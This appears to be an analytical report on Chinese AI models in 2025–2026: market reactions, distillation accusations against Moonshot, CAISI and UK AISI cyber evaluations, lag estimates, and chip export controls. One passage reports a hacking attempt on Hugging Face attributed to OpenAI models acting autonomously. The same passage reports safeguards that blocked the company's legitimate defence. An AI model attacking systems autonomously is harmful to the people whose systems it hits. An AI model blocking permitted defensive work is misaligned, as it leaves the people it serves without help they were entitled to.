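Reporters disagreed about the cause on the day. CNN led with Moonshot. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, cited "chip fatigue", high valuations and the Iran war, and did not name Moonshot. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Bloomberg that the "ostensible reasons" were oil prices and the new Chinese model. The evidence probably doesn't support a more confident explanation than his.

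### Why did some models alarm investors more than others?

Kimi K3 drew a much stronger reaction than DeepSeek V4 Pro had three months earlier. This counts against the idea that investors reacted less to each new Chinese model simply because they had seen so many, though that would explain the calm of 2025.

Investors may instead have learned from 2025, when Nvidia's revenue grew after R1, that they had good reason to doubt a cheap, capable model would reduce orders for chips. They would still sell shares in companies that compete with Moonshot. Nvidia's small loss and quick recovery fit this account, as does Taboga's observation that the July fall hit rival Chinese AI companies hardest. Alphabet and Meta also fell further than Nvidia on the day, but the Chinese rivals are better evidence because they had little to do with Iran or Netflix.

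The size of the surprise probably matters more than the model's quality. Share prices already reflect investors' expectations, so only news that differs from those expectations should move them. DeepSeek compared V3.1 with its own earlier models and acknowledged a lag of several months in the V4 paper, so neither release gave investors much reason to revise their view of the gap. Before Kimi K3, American policymakers and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios. Kimi K3 seemed to be weeks behind, so it came as a surprise, much as R1 had. This explanation is hard to test because nobody surveyed investors' expectations before each release, and inferring surprise from a fall in share prices would be circular.

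Timing made Kimi K3's effect look larger than it was. Chip shares had just had their best quarter ever but had been falling since late June, and some fund managers were already cutting their holdings. On Friday morning, Kimi K3 gave investors who wanted to sell a reason to do so. A release in a calm week would probably have produced smaller moves and fewer headlines.

### A threat to prices

R1 frightened investors mainly because it seemed to show that good AI needed fewer chips. Kimi K3 offered much less support for that idea. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and within 48 hours of its release Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was close to exceeding its computing capacity. However, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said that a new training method achieved the same performance for half the cost and computing power,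 though that is the company's own figure.

The more direct threat was to American AI companies' prices. If one of them cut its prices by 40% to match Kimi K3's discount to Opus 4.8, it would have to sell two-thirds more usage to keep the same revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic still had no listed shares, so a stock index would not have shown any loss in their value.

Lower prices for AI models could still hurt chipmakers eventually. AI companies pay for computing power with their revenue and with money from investors hoping for future profits, so they would order less if both shrank. Towfighi and Isidore described this chain of effects, which may explain why investors sold chip shares on news of a model that needs plenty of chips. But the effect would be slow and uncertain, because customers who switch to Kimi K3 also need chips to run it. A fall of about 2% in Nvidia's shares is a plausible response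 to such a risk.

The surprise and the price threat together seem to best explain why Kimi K3 got a reaction at all, and what investors had learned from 2025 seems to best explain why Nvidia's part of it was small. But only two releases drew a strong reaction and a handful drew little or none, so several other explanations would also fit.

### Washington's accusation and Moonshot's reply

Officials in Washington reacted more strongly than investors had. According to Chow, many people there now thought American policy was at a crossroads over how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to persuade other countries to use American AI. Restricting Chinese models would protect American companies from cheaper competition at home, but Axios pointed out that it could also lose them users abroad, where Moonshot would still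 be free to compete.

The government's first public moves concerned suspected theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was examining whether Chinese developers had built their models on stolen American intellectual property. He said it would consider sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

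The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot by name. He wrote in a post, quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

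Moonshot had denied the distillation rumours on 21 July, a day before Kratsios wrote, when Huang Zhenxin told reporters that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that it was not a copy of an existing model. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*, though Nvidia would have had reason to play down claims that its chips were reaching China.

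Several outside researchers objected that Kratsios had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The timing also weakens his claim, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, which gave Moonshot at most about six weeks to learn from it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for Kimi K3's performance. He had no motive to flatter Moonshot, since in the same post he attacked open-weight models for reducing the returns on frontier research.

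Six weeks could still have been long enough for Fable to make a smaller contribution. Developers build a model's basic abilities in a long first stage called pretraining, then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that answers from other companies' models matter mainly for post-training. Moonshot might therefore have made most of its progress itself and used Fable to refine the result.

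Later reports make it fairly plausible that Moonshot does distil American models. Anthropic had already accused it of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company, who said that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models. The source is anonymous, and none of this shows that Fable made Kimi K3 as good as it was.

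### What the government did

For at least four months, the US did not act on the threat to put Moonshot on the Entity List. It had already delayed similar listings to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of several government departments had approved adding those firms in June, but the administration held off. The same motive may have applied to Moonshot, since President Trump was expecting to meet Xi Jinping in September when Kratsios made his accusation.

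The Commerce Department next added companies on 23 November. Its previous additions were in October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The seven new entries were a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. Moonshot was not among them, and the department's stated concern was chip diversion, not distillation.

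Moonshot is more exposed to a chip rule that took effect four days earlier and limits Chinese companies' use of large data centres abroad. It rents much of its computing power overseas, and a person familiar with its operations estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Kimi K3 may have strengthened the case for the rule, since Kratsios had complained in July about chips in Thailand. But the rule also followed weeks of scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, which gave officials a reason to act regardless of Moonshot's releases.

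## How large was the gap when it was measured?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios put it only weeks behind the best American models. A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 scored less than half as high as those models on a test of hacking ability. By then CAISI, the American agency, had been publishing results on Chinese models for almost ten months.

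### CAISI's tests, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models (R1, a revised R1 from May 2025, and V3.1) and four American models on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and in cyber tasks, which test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in both areas. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

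In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and came within half a point of it on a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

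CAISI's two broad evaluations in 2026 showed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the Chinese model first. Every row uses the same mathematics test and the same software test (SWE-bench Verified). The cyber test is Cybench for Kimi K2 Thinking and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a harder set of hacking challenges, for the other two.

| Chinese model | OpenAI model | Mathematics | Software repair | Cyber |
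|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | 84 to 92 | 56 to 63 | 40 to 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 97 to 100 | 74 to 81 | 32 to 71 |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 99 to 100 | 75 to 81 | 39 to 71 |

The mathematics gap almost disappeared as the test approached saturation, the software gap stayed at six or seven points, and the cyber gap never fell below 30 points.

In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable on cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

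The lag was only four months despite a 31-point deficit in hacking challenges, probably because American models improved suddenly in April 2026. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that British testers had seen. GLM-5.2 could therefore equal the best model of February and still be far below the best of April.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's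 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

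The comparison is narrower than the headlines about it suggested. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the 76.2% belongs to versions that the public can't use. They also ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they gave no lag in months. A minimum can be worked out from CAISI's earlier report, in which GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored less than that almost three months after GPT-5.5 came out. (GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the second report than in the first, so the two runs are not identical, but the difference is too small to change the order.)

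The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified solutions on the company's hardest set of problems.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other work. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Kimi K2 Thinking had the same weakness in 2025, long before Fable 5 existed, although Moonshot could have been distilling older Claude models then.

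### Measurements from outside the US government

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag between open-weight and closed models, at three months in an earlier edition and four months for early 2026. These figures are compatible because the seven-month average includes the long lags of earlier years.

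R1, the model behind the January 2025 panic, scored 139.3 on this index, and o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 142.7. The American frontier gains about 14 points a year, so the 3.4-point gap is about three months of progress. Counting the month since o1's release, R1 was about four months behind. That was unusually close to the frontier, which partly justifies the alarm.

A rival model can match a famous one and still be months behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scores DeepSeek's V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on a composite of four tests, nearly a tie, but GPT-4o had come out seven months earlier.

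UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as CAISI had also found, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

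On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations, and a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or just because it can't keep a long plan going. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. UK AISI warns that the study, which covers only cyber tasks, does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

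Stanford's AI Index gives the smallest gaps because it uses Arena's ratings, which come from visitors' votes. According to the 2025 edition, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the lead at 2.7% in March 2026. It also puts DeepSeek's R1 only five points, or about 0.4%, behind in February 2025. This differs from the 2025 edition's figure, probably because Arena has since revised its ratings. By either figure, the gap was larger in 2026 than a year earlier, although Stanford HAI described it in 2026 as "effectively closed".

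The same chapter describes a slightly larger gap in quite different language. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, and says this gap "reopened". That lead is about 48 points, compared with 39 for a lead of 2.7%. The trend since 2024 may justify the different wording, but a reader who sees only the two headings would think the gaps were very different in size.

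### How the choice of index changes the answer

On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored 57 points in July 2026 and the leading American model scored 60. In August, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 both scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the leader scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

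The gap between American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from three points to 18 in about three months. But Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and scores on the new version are lower. The best Chinese score fell by 13 points, and Chinese models cannot have become that much worse. Some of the wider gap may be real, since American companies had also released stronger models. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same models on both versions.

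Between those two readings, in early October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap on LiveBench had narrowed to a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Within two months, a reader could have learned both that the gap was at a record low and that Chinese models scored less than three-quarters as much as the leader.

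The measured lag also depends on how the months are counted, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two older American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods. Counting from the American model just above the follower makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. The third method compares smooth trend lines drawn through both countries' scores.

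Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, lagged by five, six or eight months, depending on the comparison used. Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, eight months older, had scored 150.0. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. At a rate of 14 points a year, that 6.6-point lead is a little under six months.

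*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the first of these methods to Artificial Analysis's scores from June 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The 3.4-month gap does not reflect the 60 points that Anthropic's Fable 5 already had.

### Objections to CAISI

CAISI keeps some of its tests secret, so outsiders cannot repeat them or check whether they are fair. This matters because the largest gaps in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro were mostly on tests that are not public. The model was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the six public tests of mathematics, science and software repair. It trailed by more than 30 points on only three tests: PortBench, a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation shares with only a few parties, and a set of hacking challenges. The hacking challenges are public, but CAISI estimated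 DeepSeek's score on them from a sample.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Other evaluations suggest that Chinese models do worse when nobody could have prepared for the test. *GLM-5.2 Is the New Best Open Model* describes that pattern and argues that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts that GLM-5.3's benchmark scores are real but describes it as probably a narrower model than the American leaders. Such narrowness would explain why CAISI's private tests show larger gaps than public ones, though it doesn't prove that PortBench is a good test. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

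Critics can also object to how CAISI compares costs. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance. In 2026 it excluded American models that were much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

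UK AISI's figures look very different. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro was less capable on that task, so the results were not equivalent. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. CAISI's comparison is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality from any country, while UK AISI's is useful to one who currently pays for a well-known American model.

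The most obvious objection is that the US government was judging a rival country's models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its first report to announce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The report supported the claim about DeepSeek much better than the claim about American dominance, because the only Chinese models CAISI had tested were DeepSeek's. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's V3.1 at 138.5, below what o1 had scored eight months earlier, but it scored a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 at 145.3 and GPT-5 at 150. Testing the Alibaba model would probably have more than halved the gap.

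CAISI's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cost-efficient and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced some of the developers' own results to check that it had set the models up correctly.

Other estimates of the gap for the same models are mostly shorter than CAISI's, but none is zero. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months and UK AISI estimated five on short cyber tasks. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind, compared with 3.4 months on Artificial Analysis. CAISI and UK AISI agree almost exactly on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, but their governments are allies and they sometimes test models together, so this is not fully independent confirmation. CAISI's overall estimates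 are probably at the high end of the reasonable range, and its choice of tests explains much of that.

### The case that China has caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view in his 2026 essay "China has caught up in frontier AI." In July he described the stakes to a reporter as "whether it is the United States or China that provides the digital lifeblood" of the world economy, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. If that is the contest, having the best model matters less than having models that people around the world can and do use.

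There is good evidence for parity in that sense. Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on Artificial Analysis in July and beat the American models in Arena's front-end coding ranking. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance" were driving American companies to adopt Chinese models. The Washington Post reported that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had to defend itself against a hacking attempt in July 2026, which The Decoder attributes to OpenAI models acting autonomously. The safeguards on Hugging Face's commercial AI tools misclassified the defence as an attack and blocked its requests, so the company used a Chinese model that was weaker but more useful for that job.

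The case that Chinese models have caught up is much weaker for frontier ability. No Chinese model has ever held the top score on Epoch AI's index, and the large cyber gap in July is hard to reconcile with parity. The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers may be able to stay close behind American ones but not overtake them.

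In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, disputes the argument that China's talent, electricity and data will soon put it ahead, whatever the benchmarks show. She cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She also points out that China's large supply of electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

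Much of the disagreement is about whether a lag of about six months matters. It hardly matters to a company that wants help with customer emails, but it matters much more when the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones can't. Mythos Preview was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which predicts that China will have an equivalent within months. Defenders could use those months to fix the weaknesses such a model would find.

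### Public claims and measured lags

The latest estimates of the gap, from November 2026 and around the start of December, are mostly between three and seven months. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, which compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. The nine months in the article's headline is a projection, based partly on the idea that chip limits will slow Chinese developers.

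Public claims have varied far more than the measurements. In January 2026, TIME ran the headline *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*. In April, Caixin Global covered the Stanford report under the headline *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, still gave the United States a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). His estimate was closer to the measured lags than most headlines were.

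The table sets such claims beside measurements from about the same time.

| Date | Public claim | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Marc Andreessen: R1 is "AI's Sputnik moment" | R1 about four months behind, from Epoch AI's scores |
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick: "American AI dominates" | DeepSeek V3.1 at least eight months behind, from Epoch AI's scores, but Alibaba's best model much closer |
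| January 2026 | TIME: China "caught up" | Seven months on average since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global: "near parity" | DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 1 May) |
| June 2026 | David Sacks: six to nine months | GLM-5.2 six months behind (CAISI) or 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| July 2026 | Axios: China "erased America's AI lead" | Open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks (UK AISI, before it had tested Kimi K3) |
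| October 2026 | China Daily: gap of about 3%, "the lowest on record" | 81.1 to 83.4 on LiveBench, with no lag in months (The Business Times) |
| November 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee: "near-frontier performance" | Six to seven months (Epoch AI), and 47 to 65 on Artificial Analysis (Ahmed) |

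## How were catch-up claims used in the dispute over chip exports?

The United States had restricted chip sales to China for more than two years when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within days, supporters and opponents of the restrictions both cited the model as proof that they were right. They disagreed mainly about how many chips DeepSeek had and what it could have built with more, and less about how good R1 was.

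### Two readings of DeepSeek

Opponents of the controls argued roughly as follows:

1. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI by limiting the chips available for training.
2. DeepSeek came close to the best American models with about 2,000 weakened chips.
3. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't stop Chinese developers, and may push them to find cheaper methods and make their own chips.
4. The controls cost American companies sales in China and money spent on compliance.
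5. So the controls do more harm than good, and Washington should relax them.

According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales under the export controls, was among those who said after DeepSeek that the controls had failed. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* accepted much of this reasoning but drew a milder conclusion. It compared the controls with those the United States and its allies placed on exports to communist countries during the Cold War, which delayed those countries' access to technology but did not prevent it. It advised policymakers to expect chip controls to slow China, not stop it.

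The best-known case for the opposite view came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published days after Nvidia's shares fell. His argument was roughly this:

1. Models get better as developers spend more computing power on them.
2. Better methods make each chip go further, but developers use the saving to train stronger models, not to buy fewer chips.
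3. American companies will have methods as good as DeepSeek's, so whoever has more chips will still build the stronger models.
4. China can't make enough good chips itself, so it depends on American ones.
5. DeepSeek showed that China has engineers who can make full use of those chips, so keeping the chips from them matters more than before.

Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's low cost was a breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year, so matching American models from a year earlier should cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a saving of about eightfold would be normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it spent $30 million, an eighth would be just under $4 million, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million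 was not unusually low. But the fourfold rate is Amodei's guess and Anthropic has not published the exact cost, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

R1's quality is not enough to support the claim, made in the case against the export controls, that chips don't matter. The controls are supposed to make DeepSeek's models worse than they would be with more chips. R1 showed only what DeepSeek could do with the chips it had, so it can't be used to measure how much better a model DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many.

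Amodei's case is hard to disprove because he claimed only that "well-enforced" controls could keep millions of chips out of China. Supporters can blame poor enforcement for any strong Chinese model. Anthropic later attributed Chinese developers' small lag to loopholes and distillation, and wrote that closing both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Judging whether that is an excuse or a fair description requires knowing where Chinese developers get their chips.

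### How short of chips was DeepSeek?

If DeepSeek had plenty of chips, its success says little about what a shortage does. Amodei thought it was not much more constrained than American companies. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, perhaps a half to a third of what the major American companies had. (He had told interviewers that all 50,000 were H100s, and corrected this in the essay.)

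Many of those chips would have been legal purchases. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023 and was still selling the H20 there when R1 came out. Only the H100s, if DeepSeek had any, must have been smuggled. Such purchases are hard to reconcile with Liang Wenfeng's remark in 2024 that the chip bans were his company's real problem, unless DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but not for what he wanted to do next.

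Other Chinese developers could also buy American chips legally. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, China legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei, China's leading chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips. R1 therefore came out while the controls still allowed many American chips into China.

Export controls also take time to have their full effect, as Lennart Heim, who studied AI chips at the think tank RAND, stressed in January 2025. Developers keep using the chips they already own, and R1 appeared only 15 months after the H800 ban. In *Full Stack* (June 2025), RAND reported that the controls were limiting Chinese developers' computing power, but it still expected China to remain at least a close second in AI.

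Amodei predicted that the gap in chips would widen, and it did. By late 2026 the United States had about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei could not fill the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027.

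The gap between the models has grown much less. Based on computing power alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured lag. Opponents of the controls can fairly take this as a sign that chips matter less than Amodei thought. Supporters reply that distillation makes up the difference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling Chinese companies' chip supply would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

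A separate claim is that the controls made Chinese developers more inventive, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major American policy events. Copies per project per week rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

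But developers have other reasons to want cheaper methods, and policy events sometimes coincide with major model releases. The Commerce Department published a new chip rule five days before R1's release, so any rise in copying around that date would be hard to attribute to the rule.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China also gets computing power in two ways that the controls were slow to block. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented remotely in data centres abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, put the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips, about one million of them rented. The institute, which was urging Washington to restrict the renting, expected the total to reach 8.8 million and the rented portion 2.8 million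 by the end of 2027.

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain because the people involved hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. The low end rests on indictments and investigative reporting. If 660,000 was a third, China had about two million H100-equivalents in all at that point, whereas a fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000. The estimates of a third and a fifth could both be roughly right if smuggling continued while China's total computing power grew faster.

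Trade records offer a partial check on claims of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap of about $3 billion. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but seldom by a factor of six.

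Renting chips abroad was legal in most cases. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases holding 15 hard drives each, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, and planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left chip rentals unregulated on purpose, because this let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and allowed Washington to threaten restrictions later.

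Rented chips may matter more than their share of China's computing power suggests, because large data centres hold them in clusters big enough to train a leading model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computing power makes up about a fifth of China's total but a third of what Chinese companies could use for frontier training. In April 2026, before rebuilding the model behind its estimates, the newsletter put the share of the total at more than a third. It describes its numbers as "illustrative, not gospel".

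If the Institute for Progress is right, more than two-fifths of China's AI computing power comes from smuggling or renting. The strength of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 is then good evidence that the controls were leaky, but it doesn't show much about what tight controls would do. Opponents of the controls can reply that controls always leak. The best evidence against that comes from Malaysia, which began to require export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, although some buyers may have switched to other routes or to renting.

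### What officials said at each step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. The table lists the main decisions and the reason officials gave for each.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Military uses |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, which caught the H800 | Closing loopholes |
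| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need | Delaying China's advanced AI and its chip industry |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, requiring licences for many more countries | Keeping the strongest AI from malicious actors |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | "Ill-conceived and counterproductive" |
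| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule covering companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones | Trade talks with China |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with 25% going to the government | American jobs and revenue |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences required for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Stopping evasion of existing rules |
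| 23 November 2026 | Blacklisting of Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of chips |

None of these reasons refers to a particular Chinese model. This is only weak evidence that the models had no influence, because officials justify export controls on national security and foreign policy grounds and have little reason to discuss test scores in a rule.

The first two rounds of export controls preceded DeepSeek's fame by more than a year. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials described their target as chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia had satisfied the 2022 limits by slowing the H800's connections to other chips. In 2023 BIS replaced its connection-speed test with one based on performance density, a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

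BIS came closest to naming Chinese AI as the target in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, listed "delaying China's development of advanced AI" among the aims of that month's rules. The rules came out before DeepSeek released V3. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release, so neither action could have been a response to R1.

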